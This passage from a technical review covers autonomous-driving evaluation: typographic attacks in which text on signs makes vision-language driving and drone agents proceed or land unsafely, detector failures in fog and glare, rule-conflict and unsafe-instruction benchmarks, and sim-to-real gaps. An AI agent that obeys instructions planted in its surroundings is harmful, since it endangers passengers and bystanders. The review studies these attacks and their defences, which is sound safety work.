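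In one scene, DriveLM correctly stopped despite a sign telling it to proceed, but it proceeded when the same word appeared in different colours. A tester who tried only the first version would have recorded a pass. The attack doesn't depend entirely on fine-tuned colours, though. With GPT-4o, plain black-and-white signs made DriveLM proceed in 66% of tests, compared with 84% after the full search. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the researchers' examples.

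In one example from the robotic car, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the obstacle and the danger of a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. If the explanation is accurate, the model perceived the scene correctly but gave the sign's text too much weight, a problem that a better camera wouldn't fix.

The robotic-car trial was an open-loop test with real images. The researchers took photographs with the car's camera under varied lighting and positions, and scored the model's answer to each one. The comparison photographs contained no sign, so they can't separate the effect of the words from that of an extra object in view. A sign with irrelevant text would have been a better control. The closed-loop evidence comes from a simulated drone, which always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign and went to the hazardous one in 92% of runs when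 the sign was present.

The results apply to agents that let an unmodified, general-purpose model choose the action. None of the tested agents was a production robotaxi, which may have lidar, a map and a separate system that brakes for obstacles regardless of the text on a sign. Burbano and colleagues justify using unmodified models by saying that commercial autonomous vehicles allow it, but they cite documentation for a drone autopilot. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

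The underlying weakness is common, though. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. Text can also do harm by slowing a model's response, even if the answer doesn't change. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines how text in a robot's surroundings can cause this delay. At 50 km/h, each extra second of delay adds 14 m to a car's stopping distance.

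### Dirt, glare and half-hidden signs

Signs are usually hard to read for reasons other than a deliberate attack. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US standards agency NIST measured whether detectors recognise a stop sign early enough to act on it. They simulated a car approaching at 30 mph in CARLA, ran five detectors on the camera images and averaged the detectors' confidence that a stop sign was present. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, the distance needed for a comfortable stop on a dry road.

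The first set of 972 scenarios varied cloud, rain, fog and the sun's position, with different degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 added harsher weather and more obstacles, including graffiti and altered signs. In clear weather with nothing in the way, the detectors passed easily, and many other scenarios also gave good results. Fog and low light did the most damage among the weather conditions. The researchers describe several failures in detail:

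| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Where it reached 0.75 to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, parked ambulance partly hiding the sign | Near 0 | Below 13.55 m |
| Rain at night, same obstruction | Near 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | About 8 m |

A car that first recognised the sign from 13.55 m away would still be travelling at about 30 km/h when it reached the sign, assuming a reaction time of half a second and emergency braking.

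Confidence sometimes fell as the car got closer. In the night-time case it reached 0.68, fell to 0.55 and then recovered. When the researchers altered the sign's colour, contrast and texture in clear weather, confidence dropped from 0.65 at 35 m to 0.15 at 32 m. A planner that responded to each frame separately might start braking and then stop. The memory that Wang and colleagues found would help, because one confident reading would be enough.

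The researchers used general-purpose detectors and had not trained them on road scenes, so the distances don't necessarily apply to a commercial car. The average also hides disagreement, since 0.40 could mean that two of the five detectors were certain and three detected nothing. If the ambulance hid so much of the sign that a human couldn't have recognised it at 25 m either, the test was impossible to pass at that speed. Perception also degraded in a few runs with a real vehicle, but the team did far less testing on the road than in simulation.

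Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025) report in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* that detection accuracy fell by 35% when sunlight washed out more than a quarter of the sign's area. Misreadings became four times as likely when lens flare covered more than a tenth of the sign or light. These figures come from a single preprint, and the thresholds may differ for other cameras.

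### What defences cost when the sign is genuine

A car that ignored every suspicious sign would resist all of these attacks, but it would also drive past real stop signs.

Checking the camera's detections against a map works well for permanent signs. If stickers hide a stop sign from the camera, the map still shows it, and if a fake appears on a main road, the map shows none. The check is less reliable for temporary signs. Vassilev and colleagues point out that stop signs can appear suddenly near roadworks and school buses, and that stored maps may not update at once. Suppose, for illustration, that of 1,000 stop signs missing from the map, 990 are genuine and ten are fake. A car that follows the map when it conflicts with the camera would avoid ten needless stops but ignore 990 real signs.

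The car could instead stop if either the map or the camera indicates a stop sign. It would then obey temporary signs and resist hiding attacks, but it would also stop for every fake sign and wherever a road crew had permanently removed a sign. This still seems the better rule on slow streets, but it may not be on fast roads, where a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash. Wang and colleagues found no evidence in websites or manuals that 12 of the 13 brands they identified as offering sign recognition combine it with other sources such as maps. Many cars may therefore rely on the camera alone.

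Tracking over time involves a similar trade. Suppose a car reads a genuine sign correctly in 90% of the stretches on its approach and accepts a fake in 50%, again independently. Over five stretches, the outcome depends on how many readings the car requires:

| Rule for accepting a sign | Genuine signs accepted | Fake signs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reading is enough (as with memory) | Over 99.9% | 97% |
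| Majority of five | 99% | 50% |
| All five | 59% | 3% |

Here, majority voting barely affects recognition of genuine signs and halves the success rate of a moderately effective fake. It does little against an error that persists across frames. If a sticker fools the network in 85% of frames, as in Eykholt and colleagues' drive-by test, a majority vote over five independent frames will be wrong about 97% of the time. The car also gets closer to the sign while it collects frames. At 30 mph, a car that first detects a sign at 40 m has about one second before it reaches NIST's comfortable stopping distance.

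Joshi and colleagues combine voting over time, a check that a mid-range and a long-range camera agree, and filters that smooth the image and flag unusual inputs. They report that this combination reduced attack success from 37.4% to 18.2%, with a detection score of 79.8%. That overall score doesn't show how many genuine signs the agreement check rejects. The check should help against dirt or flare on one lens, but both cameras see the same sticker on a sign. Waiting for both cameras to read the sign also causes a delay. If the long-range camera can read a sign at 80 m and the mid-range camera only at 30 m, the car loses 50 m of warning. The remaining 30 m is only about 3 m more than NIST's formula gives for a comfortable stop from 50 km/h on a dry road.

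The simplest defence for vision-language models is to filter out written text. This would probably stop most attacks like CHAI, but the car could no longer respond to a handwritten "road flooded" sign or a flagger's paddle. Burbano and colleagues reject filtering for that reason, and also doubt that a car on a public street could authenticate everyone with a legitimate reason to direct it. They propose that the model check whether an instruction is appropriate given the surroundings and its task, but they don't test a way of doing this. A car that can't read would get a perfect score on a test made up only of malicious signs, so the test also needs flaggers whose signs the car should obey.

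## Tests of conflicting traffic rules and instructions

A car that reads a sign or a gesture correctly still has to decide what to do when another cue contradicts it. Researchers have tested this decision with multiple-choice questions, simulated drives past signs, and instructions that would be dangerous to follow in the current scene. The scores range from under 3% to over 90%, partly because the tests require the system to do different parts of the driving task.

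### How DriveCombo builds a conflict between rules

Earlier question sets on traffic law mostly cover one rule at a time. DriveQA (2025), for example, has 474,000 questions about American rules, each based on a single rule and a still image. Ma and colleagues argue that such tests make vision-language models look more capable than they are. They built DriveCombo, a set of about 70,000 multiple-choice questions that includes questions about rules that apply at the same time.

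The process starts with driving manuals and traffic codes from China, the US, the UK, Japan and Australia. A language model, with human checks, splits them into atomic rules, each of which links one situation to one action. The model labels the action, whether the rule permits, requires or forbids that action, and whether the situation is static, such as a sign, or dynamic, such as an approaching vehicle.

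In an invented example, one rule requires a driver to turn left when an officer signals a left turn, and another forbids turning left while the left-turn arrow is red. The pair meets the definition of a conflict given earlier because one rule requires an action that the other forbids. A language model then checks whether the officer's signal and the red arrow can occur in the same place at the same time, and here they can.

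Next, a language model writes a scene for the pair, in which a car waits in the left-turn lane at a red arrow while an officer in the junction beckons it to turn. The language model converts the description into a structured list of objects, positions and movements, which software turns into a scenario for the CARLA simulator. A camera at the front of the car records four frames. The model under test receives these frames, the question "What should the driver do in this situation?" and four options, which here might be to turn left, wait for the arrow, pull over or reverse.

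DriveCombo settles the answer with a fixed ranking:

1. Pedestrian safety
2. Giving way to emergency vehicles
3. Directions from a person on the spot
4. Traffic lights
5. Traffic signs
6. Road markings
7. Right of way between road users
8. Defensive driving
9. Emergency exceptions

The officer's signal overrides the arrow, so the car should turn left unless a pedestrian is crossing. The opposite case, in which the officer stops cars at a green arrow, is not a conflict by DriveCombo's definition and appears at a lower level of difficulty.

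Under a separate rule for speed limits, two limits conflict if no speed satisfies both, as with a minimum of 110 km/h on an expressway and a maximum of 30 km/h in thick fog. The ranking handles this pair badly. If the minimum is on a sign and the fog limit counts as defensive driving, it ranks the sign higher and treats driving at 110 km/h in fog as the correct answer.

Ma and colleagues keep each country's rules separate, but they appear to use the same ranking for all five countries, and they cite Chinese law for it. The ranking puts emergency exceptions last, whereas California lets a driver disobey a traffic signal to avoid a collision.

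The check that two rules can coexist may remove some of the most realistic conflicts. The published instructions for this step include an example in which some signs permit merging and another forbids it. The example labels this combination impossible because merging cannot be both permitted and forbidden in the same place, but a road crew can leave both kinds of sign standing.

### What the 14 models scored

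DriveCombo has five levels. Level 1 covers single rules, levels 2 to 4 combine compatible rules in static, dynamic or mixed situations, and level 5 covers rules that conflict. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly from images.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pro | 87 | 84 | 72 | 70 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 82 | 71 | 70 | 44 |
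| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 77 | 70 | 68 | 43 |
| GLM-4.5V (106B) | 80 | 78 | 70 | 68 | 42 |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 79 | 76 | 69 | 65 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 72 | 68 | 64 | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81 | 73 | 70 | 62 | 38 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 74 | 67 | 66 | 63 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 72 | 67 | 64 | 55 | 35 |
| GPT-5 nano | 74 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 64 | 59 | 55 | 52 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 59 | 48 | 46 | 45 | 27 |
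| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 52 | 49 | 46 | 42 | 26 |
| Qwen3-VL (2B) | 62 | 59 | 57 | 53 | 25 |

Guessing would score 25%, so the last three models did no better than chance on conflicts. Thirty human drivers answered 100 questions from each level and scored over 98%.

Poor vision accounts for little of the drop in scores at level 5. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5 pro's score on conflicts rose only from 44% to 47%. With relevant passages from the rule books and a prompt to reason step by step, the 8B version of Qwen3-VL improved from 35% to 41%. It reached 60% after additional training on DriveCombo's questions. Conflicts were harder when a scene involved more rules, and GPT-5 pro scored 35% with five.

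Some of the apparent errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, and it, GPT-5 pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had to approve every question in the set. All three are also among the models tested. They approved every question when shown the proposed answer and an explanation, but when answering from the written description themselves, each chose the keyed answer less than half the time at level 5. They may have needed the explanation to learn the ranking, or they may approve answers too readily. Human experts checked only 5% of the approved questions. In one worked example in the question-writing prompt, the explanation supports option A but the key lists B, possibly because of a typing error.

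The prompt also requires borderline situations and correct answers that are not simply the safest choice, so a model can't score well by always choosing to stop. But the borderline situations make the human score surprising, because drivers who had not seen the ranking would probably disagree about them. The paper doesn't report whether the drivers saw the ranking.

### From answering questions to driving

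Picking "turn left" from a list does not show that a model would notice the officer in time, wait for a pedestrian or complete the turn. The list also helps the model by presenting turning on red as an action to consider.

In a small driving test, Ma and colleagues converted DriveCombo scenes into 15 short closed-loop routes and ran two end-to-end driving systems on them. UniAD's driving score was 27.6, compared with 45.8 on the standard Bench2Drive routes, and VAD's was 26.7, compared with 42.4. Each system completed two of the 15 routes successfully, a rate only slightly below its usual one. The routes differ from the standard ones in more than their rules, so the lower scores may have other causes. The test also can't show whether better answers lead to better driving, because the driving systems weren't the models that answered the questions.

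The researchers trained two vision-language models on DriveCombo and measured how closely their planned paths matched recorded human driving. For one model, LLaVA-1.6, they report that the average error fell 17.3%, from 3.24 m to 2.68 m. But the errors they list for one, two and three seconds ahead average 2.83 m, a fall of about 13%. Training on DriveQA instead of DriveCombo reduced the error to 2.91 m, so the combined rules added little by this measure. The test was open-loop and used ordinary driving, in which few scenes are likely to involve a rule conflict.

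### The same scene under another country's law

The correct answer to a conflict also depends on where the car is. Although DriveCombo's questions name the country, the six commercial models averaged 86% on single American rules and 74% on single Japanese rules. On conflicts, they averaged 43% for American rules and 37% for Japanese rules.

*GEODRIVE-BENCH*, by a different team also led by someone named Ma, requires a model to infer the country from licence plates, signs and other details in a scene. Ma and colleagues took images from driving datasets in China, Japan, Singapore, the UK, India and the US, and looked for scenes in 13 kinds of situation where national rules or customs differ. For example, a driver may often turn right on red in the US and China but generally not in Japan, Singapore or the UK. To confirm that local rules mattered, the researchers kept each scene fixed, substituted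 other countries' rules and discarded unsuitable questions. This and basic quality filtering cut about 17,000 candidates to 5,800, and a final check left 5,053.

Every open-source model's accuracy on the same type of task varied by tens of percentage points between countries. In the error analysis, most mistakes came from not knowing or applying the local rule, and fewer from misreading the image. Supplying the right rule recovered much of the lost accuracy, but supplying a mismatched rule greatly reduced accuracy, as described earlier.

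Hiding the country makes this a harder test of knowledge than a deployed car would face, since the car can get its country from satellite positioning. A wrong answer may mean that the model mistook Singapore for Japan. The errors that remain when the model already has the correct rule are more relevant, because a robotaxi company can supply the local traffic code but still depends on the model to apply it.

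### Routes that tempt a planner past a sign

Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficSignBench*, tested driving itself, in closed loop. They added 34 traffic signs to the MetaDrive simulator, each with a program that detects violations. The signs follow Russian rules, which conform to the Vienna Convention, and the simulated roads come from maps of Moscow. Some signs only end a restriction or duplicate another sign's effect, so the 34 signs yield 29 types of scenario:

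| Group | Scenario types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 6 | Yield to pedestrians at a crosswalk |
| Speed | 4 | Slow to a posted limit |
| Obstacles | 8 | Change lanes to pass a blocked section |
| Routing | 11 | Avoid a road with a no-entry sign |

For each type, the researchers set aside 20 maps for testing and made ten variants of each map, which gives 5,800 test scenes. Every scene is set up so that the rule affects what the vehicle under test should do. At a yield sign, for example, a line of cars on the main road starts moving as the vehicle approaches.

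In the routing scenes, the most direct route conflicts with a sign. Suppose a destination is 200 m away through a street with a no-entry sign and 350 m away by another street. A planner that minimises distance would take the first street despite the sign.

The main measure counts a run as a success only if the car obeys the target sign and reaches its destination. In the example, only a car that takes the 350 m route succeeds. A car that takes the short street fails because it disobeys the sign. A car that stops in front of the sign breaks no rule, but it fails because it doesn't reach its destination.

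Eight standard planners succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of cases, averaged over the scenario types. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, reached its destination in 74% of runs but had the lowest joint score, 2.9%. In the routing scenes, no standard planner scored above 1.1%.

These scores are not as bad as they sound, because the standard planners had no explicit access to the traffic rules. Five of them were versions of a simple car-following formula that adjusts speed to the traffic ahead and has no mechanism for rejecting a prohibited street. The results show that a planner can score well on ordinary driving measures without taking signs into account, but not that these planners would fail if they received the signs.

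Smirnova and colleagues tested that by retraining PlanT-2, a planner that learns by imitating recorded trajectories. They first added hard-coded rules, such as braking before a stop line, to the eight standard planners and ran the modified planners on the training scenes. For each scene, they kept up to two of the best successful drives. They also gave PlanT-2 the identity of each sign and a memory of the sign currently in force, so that a speed limit continued to apply after the car had passed the sign.

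| Scenario group | PlanT-2 before | After retraining | Best planner with hard-coded rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 5.8% | 57.2% | 82.6% |
| Speed | 29.8% | 96.2% | 98.0% |
| Obstacles | 0.7% | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Routing | 1.1% | 58.4% | 68.5% |
| All types | 5.9% | 72.3% | 80.0% |

The last column shows the best result in each row, so its results come from several planners. Even planners with the rule built in failed at least a fifth of the time, mostly because they did not complete the route.

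The retrained PlanT-2 had the same problem. It violated the target sign in only 3.4% of the 5,800 runs, but in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign and never reached its destination. Counting only violations would have missed the failures with one sign, where the model complied in every run but succeeded in only 36% because it often crashed or left the road.

To check that the planner was responding to the signs, the researchers replayed 580 scenes with the signs still in place but their identities removed from the planner's input. The joint score fell from 72.8% to 15.4% overall and from 83.8% to 5.6% in the obstacle scenes. At crosswalks, where road markings and pedestrians also indicate what to do, compliance stayed at 100%.

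In the routing scenes, the shorter street is always the prohibited one, so a planner could do well by learning to take the longer street whenever it meets a sign at a fork. This check only partly addresses that weakness. Without sign identities, the retrained planner avoided the violation in 51% of routing runs, about as often as if it had picked one of the two streets at random. With sign identities, it did so in 98%, so it had evidently not learned to take the longer street every time. Scenes in which the sign permits the shorter street would test whether the planner follows the sign or favors the longer street.

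The compliance figures are less certain than the joint scores. With the signs intact, the planner complied in 90.3% of the 580 scenes, compared with 96.6% of the full 5,800. A representative tenth of the runs would rarely differ from the full set by more than two percentage points, so the two analyses may have counted violations differently.

TrafficSignBench mostly tests one rule at a time, as Smirnova and colleagues acknowledge. Its scenes do not systematically pair conflicting signs, and none of its sign rules concern officers. The planners also receive each sign's type as data, so they cannot misread a sign because of stickers, dirt or fog.

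### Instructions that contradict the scene

In TrafficSignBench, the misleading goal comes from a route. Newer driving models can also take written instructions from a passenger, such as "turn left now". These models lack the separate rule-based check of older systems. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they detect when an instruction is unsafe in the current scene.

The researchers built two sets of conflicts. One, called B2D-C, has 150 closed-loop routes in CARLA, five for each of 30 dangerous situations. The vehicle receives an unsafe instruction just as the danger appears, such as an instruction to speed up to 10 m/s when a pedestrian steps out. The instructions are written text, so the test does not cover speech recognition errors.

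The other set, NavSim-C, uses 300 frames of real driving data. The researchers replaced the original route command in each frame with a command to turn left or right. The turn would cause a collision in 126 frames and would take the car off the drivable road or into the oncoming lane in the other 174.

In CARLA, the main measures are the driving score, the share of routes completed successfully and the number of infractions. For NavSim-C, the score is

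score = N · D · (5T + 5P + 2C)/12,

where N is 1 if the car causes no collision, D is 1 if it stays on the drivable road, T is 1 if it keeps a safe time to collision, P is its progress along the route from 0 to 1, and C is 1 for a comfortable ride. A car that follows the false command off the road scores zero. One that stops safely and makes no progress scores 7/12, or 58%, so needless caution costs something but much less than obedience.

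A model that ignores all instructions would do well on both sets. To detect such models, Xie and colleagues added a third test, CARLA-F, with 210 routes that have no traffic and only green lights, where the car should do exactly as instructed. SimLingo, a driving model that accepts free-form instructions, completed none of the lane changes in this test, although its developers had reported an 83% success rate for lane changes in an open-loop test. The two tests differ in their routes and scoring, but the drop to zero suggests that the model's success at proposing paths did not carry over to driving.

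The researchers' own model, SafeDriveVLA, first chooses whether to follow the instruction, follow it cautiously or override it. A second network informs that choice by predicting how the scene would develop if the car carried out the instruction immediately. SafeDriveVLA then generates the car's path.

| System | Driving score on B2D-C | Routes completed successfully | Collisions | Traffic violations | Safe instructions followed on CARLA-F |
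|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 72.8 | 36.7% | 66 | 60 | 52.4% |
| SimLingo, told to prioritise instructions | 56.3 | 12.7% | 166 | 57 | 55.6% |
| SimLingo, told to prioritise safety | 72.8 | 38.0% | 60 | 61 | 55.6% |
| SafeDriveVLA without modes or prediction | 79.2 | 45.3% | 46 | 47 | 55.1% |
| SafeDriveVLA with modes only | 87.3 | 70.5% | 40 | 10 | 59.8% |
| SafeDriveVLA | 85.9 | 67.3% | 38 | 9 | 83.0% |

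The modes reduced traffic violations from 47 to 10 but collisions only from 46 to 40. Predicting the outcome made the car better at following safe instructions and had little effect on its response to unsafe ones. Even the full model had 38 collisions in 150 routes, so it can't be relied on to filter out bad instructions.

Part of SafeDriveVLA's advantage may come from following speed instructions poorly. On empty roads, it missed the requested speed by 4.3 m/s on average, compared with 1.4 m/s for SimLingo. In 16 of the 30 dangerous situations on B2D-C, at least one of the unsafe instructions specifies or changes the car's speed. A model that doesn't follow a request to accelerate will appear to respond safely when a pedestrian is in the way, whether or not it detected the pedestrian. The score for safe instructions leaves out speed, so it can't rule this out.

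The wording may also reveal which instructions are unsafe. Many of the unsafe ones end with "ignoring other factors" or "without stopping", phrases that a considerate passenger would rarely add. Xie and colleagues intend the danger to depend on the scene. A tester could isolate the scene's effect by giving the same instruction once with the pedestrian present and once with the road clear.

SimLingo and SafeDriveVLA were each tested on a small set of 15 routes, with and without openly malicious instructions such as an order to drive through a crossing pedestrian. With the instructions, SimLingo's driving score fell from 95.7 to 76.0 and SafeDriveVLA's from 94.7 to 83.9. Because the routes were the same, the drops come from the instructions. However, a car should refuse these orders on any road, so they test obedience more than judgement of the scene.

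On NavSim-C, the researchers tested four existing models but not their own, which they had trained only on simulated images from a single camera:

| Model | Score with original commands | Score with conflicting commands |
|---|---|---|
| CuriousVLA | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.5 | 81.7 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 87.0 | 76.9 |
| AutoVLA | 88.2 | 70.7 |

AutoVLA stayed on the drivable road in 79% of the conflict cases, compared with 95% under the original commands. This drop may overstate the effect of the false command. Several of the percentages for the original commands do not correspond to a whole number of frames out of 300, so they probably come from the much larger standard test. The scenes selected for the conflict cases may be harder with any command.

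### Recognising a person's gesture

None of these driving tests uses an officer's gesture as the deciding cue. A model has to recognise the gesture before it can rank it against other cues, and the available evidence suggests that small general-purpose models recognise gestures poorly.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) filmed one actor making gestures such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow" in eight clips of one to four seconds. They divided the clips into 62 segments of eight frames and had three models assign each segment to one of nine classes. As a baseline, they classified the segments using descriptions written by licensed drivers.

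| Source of the classification | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' descriptions | 72% | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 52% | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 33% | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 15% | 0.14 |

The F1 score is calculated for each gesture. For "stop", it combines the share of the model's "stop" answers that are right with the share of real stop gestures it finds. It penalises a model that repeats one answer. Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 segments and was still right a third of the time. A car relying on that model would stop for nearly every officer, including almost all of those waving it on. VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail" 53 times.

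The setting was easier than a street in some ways, because the actor stood one to two metres from the camera against a white wall. But eight frames last only about a quarter of a second, and many gestures can't be identified from such a short movement. One driver described part of the "reverse" gesture as a signal to stop or slow down, the same mistake the models made. The actor also used informal gestures, not official police signals.

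Bossen and colleagues chose models that could run on a single graphics card, without an internet connection. Larger or newer models may do much better. So may a network trained specifically on gestures, but training data are scarce. An earlier set of 250 traffic-control sequences contains the positions of the body's joints but no images. Bossen and colleagues also filmed police directing traffic at a bicycle race, but published the 18 videos, each up to two minutes long, without labels.

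### Knowing the rule, recognising the cue and acting on it

| Test | How the system receives the cue | What it produces | What conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveCombo, written version | Description in words | One of four answers | Two rules, at level 5 |
| DriveCombo, image version | Four simulated frames | One of four answers | Two rules, at level 5 |
| GEODRIVE-BENCH | Images of real roads | One of several answers | Nothing in the scene; the law varies by country |
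| Gesture study | Short video | One of nine labels | Nothing |
| TrafficSignBench | Sign identity as data | Closed-loop driving | The shortest route and a sign, in routing scenes |
| B2D-C | Simulated camera image and written instruction | Closed-loop driving | An instruction and the scene |

To follow an officer's signal to proceed through a red light, a car has to recognise the gesture, give it priority over the light and drive through the junction safely. Suppose it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, given success at the previous steps. It then handles 0.9³, or about 73%, of encounters. A multiple-choice test of priority alone would score it at 90%. A driving test that supplied the gesture's meaning as data and its priority as a rule would also score it at 90%, because it would test only the driving.

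The most informative comparisons change one of these steps and keep the others fixed. Replacing images with text in DriveCombo raised GPT-5 pro's score on conflicts by only three percentage points, which suggests that the ranking was its main difficulty. The retrained PlanT-2 seldom broke a rule once it had the sign information, so most of its failures came from driving the rest of the route. Because these results come from different systems, they cannot be multiplied to predict how one car would behave.

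These benchmarks do not fully test whether a car obeys an officer who overrides a red light. DriveCombo's ranking covers people directing traffic, but its main test is multiple-choice. TrafficSignBench and B2D-C require the car to drive, but none of their scenarios includes such an officer.

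## Whether simulated results hold on the track and the road

Most of the driving tests described so far took place in simulation, and a simulated result can be wrong in two ways. The car may fail in simulation but cope on the road, so engineers look for a fault that isn't there, or it may pass in simulation and then fail on the road. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call the first error a false alarm and the second false confidence.

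### How the gap can create or hide a contradiction

The sim-to-real gap has several components, and each affects contradictory inputs differently. For camera images, *CARLA2Real* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2025) separates differences in content, such as which objects appear and where, from differences in appearance, meaning how the pixels look. A simulator may put an officer in the right place but draw the vest too cleanly, so the camera software recognises the officer in every simulated run. On a real street with low sun, the software may miss an officer whom the lidar detects, a disagreement between sensors that the simulation did not show. Simulation can also create a disagreement that would not occur on the road, for example if the simulated lidar returns too few points to detect an officer whom the camera software recognises.

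The 2026 review includes 105 studies of perception, but only 16 cover more than one type of sensor. Most of these studies therefore can't show whether a simulator reproduces disagreements between sensors.

Errors in simulated vehicle dynamics change which responses are possible. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 8 m/s², but the real car manages only 6 m/s² on a damp road. With a reaction time of half a second, the simulated car stops from 50 km/h in 19 m and the real one in 23 m. If an officer raises an arm to stop the car when it is 21 m from the line, only the simulated car can stop in time.

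Timing errors are one cause of the sensor misalignment described earlier. If the lidar data arrive a tenth of a second after the camera image, the positions they give for a car crossing at 50 km/h differ by 1.4 m. A simulator that samples both sensors at the same instant never produces this conflict. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats computing, scheduling and delay as a source of error separate from physics and sensing. Only two of the 235 reviewed studies model the timing of the computing hardware.

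Conflicts with the map depend on how accurately the car estimates its position. If a simulator supplies the exact position, the stored lane edges always line up with the camera image. On the road, an error of a metre or two can make an accurate map appear to contradict an accurate camera image. Seven of the reviewed studies address this component.

Simulated pedestrians are also too predictable. *HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) replaced scripted pedestrians in the CARLA simulator with 4,730 movements recorded from real people. Three driving systems that had almost no collisions on CARLA's standard test had up to 7.43 collisions per kilometre on the new one, and braked needlessly in up to 33% of cases. Each new route also has 20 pedestrians with varied behaviour, so more frequent encounters may explain part of the increase. The study had no road tests, so it can't show which test is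 closer to a real street.

A scripted officer would have the same weakness. It might raise one arm fully and hold it, while a real officer may start to signal, notice a cyclist and change the gesture. The recorded movements in HABIT may not help much, because the researchers searched for descriptions of walking and similar movement, and an officer directing traffic mostly stands still.

### A hesitating pedestrian in simulation and on a track

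To measure how often simulated results hold, researchers have to run the same cases in simulation and in the real world. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a full-size Lincoln running Apollo 3.5. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, paused and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before pausing, and how long the pause lasted.

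The researchers built a simulated copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from lidar scans and photographs. They simulated 1,294 cases and counted a case as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. About 2% were unsafe. For the track, they chose two unsafe cases (F), three that were safe but close to unsafe ones (M), and two that were safe by a wide margin (S). A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

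| Case | Walk before pausing | Pause | Closest distance in simulation | Range of closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 4.5 m | 2.7 s | 2.2 m | 2.1–6.2 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 4.2 m | 2.9 s | 1.9 m | 1.6–3.2 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.2 m | 2.1 s | 4.1 m | 7.2–7.9 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 5.0 m | 2.0 s | 4.8 m | 3.4–14.4 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 4.9 m | 1.0 s | 5.9 m | 1.9–6.4 m | 1 of 3 |
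| S1 | 6.9 m | 2.9 s | 5.5 m | 2.8–8.5 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 6.3 m | 2.5 s | 6.0 m | 6.4–9.0 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation were also safe (93.3%). These percentages are shares of runs, although the paper presents them as shares of test cases. Both unsafe cases failed at least once on the track, as did one of the five safe cases.

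### False alarms and missed failures

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 false alarms |
| Safe in simulation | 1 missed failure | 14 |

An engineer deciding whether to investigate a simulated failure needs the top row of this table, where five of eight warnings were correct. The bottom row is relevant to whether a simulation that found no failure can be trusted. The left column shows that the simulation predicted five of the six track failures.

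That last figure depends heavily on which cases the researchers took to the track. Eight of their 23 runs tested cases that were unsafe in simulation, although only 2% of all simulated cases were. Suppose a team instead ran 10,000 randomly chosen cases on the track, 200 of which were unsafe in simulation. At the rates above, 125 of those 200 would fail, along with about 650 of the 9,800 that were safe in simulation. The simulation would have missed more than 80% of the failures, even though 93% of its safe results held on the track.

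This estimate is probably too pessimistic. Ten of the 15 safe runs came from cases chosen for being close to a failure, and the one missed failure was among them. None of the five runs of comfortably safe cases failed, but five runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 45%, so the true share of failures that were missed could be anywhere from very small to more than half. The 62.5% figure is just as imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 91%, even if the runs were independent.

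Fremont and colleagues list four possible causes of mismatch:

- The car or pedestrian started from a slightly different position, for example because of GPS error.
- The simulation modelled their movement imperfectly, or the crew released the dummy at the wrong moment.
- The simulated sensor data differed from the real data, with fewer lidar points for example.
- Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation.

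The second cause is partly a fault of the track test. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically, so a person triggered it by hand when a timer ran out. To remove some of this error, the researchers measured the conditions in four track runs and simulated each run five times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not correctly model the slight slope. The five simulations of each run also differed from one another. The simulator was deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

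The same result can also have different causes in simulation and on the track. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe track runs, the planner switched back and forth between yielding and going first, and in the fifth, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The study does not report whether the simulated failures had the same causes. If they didn't, a fix developed in simulation might not correct the fault that occurred on the track.

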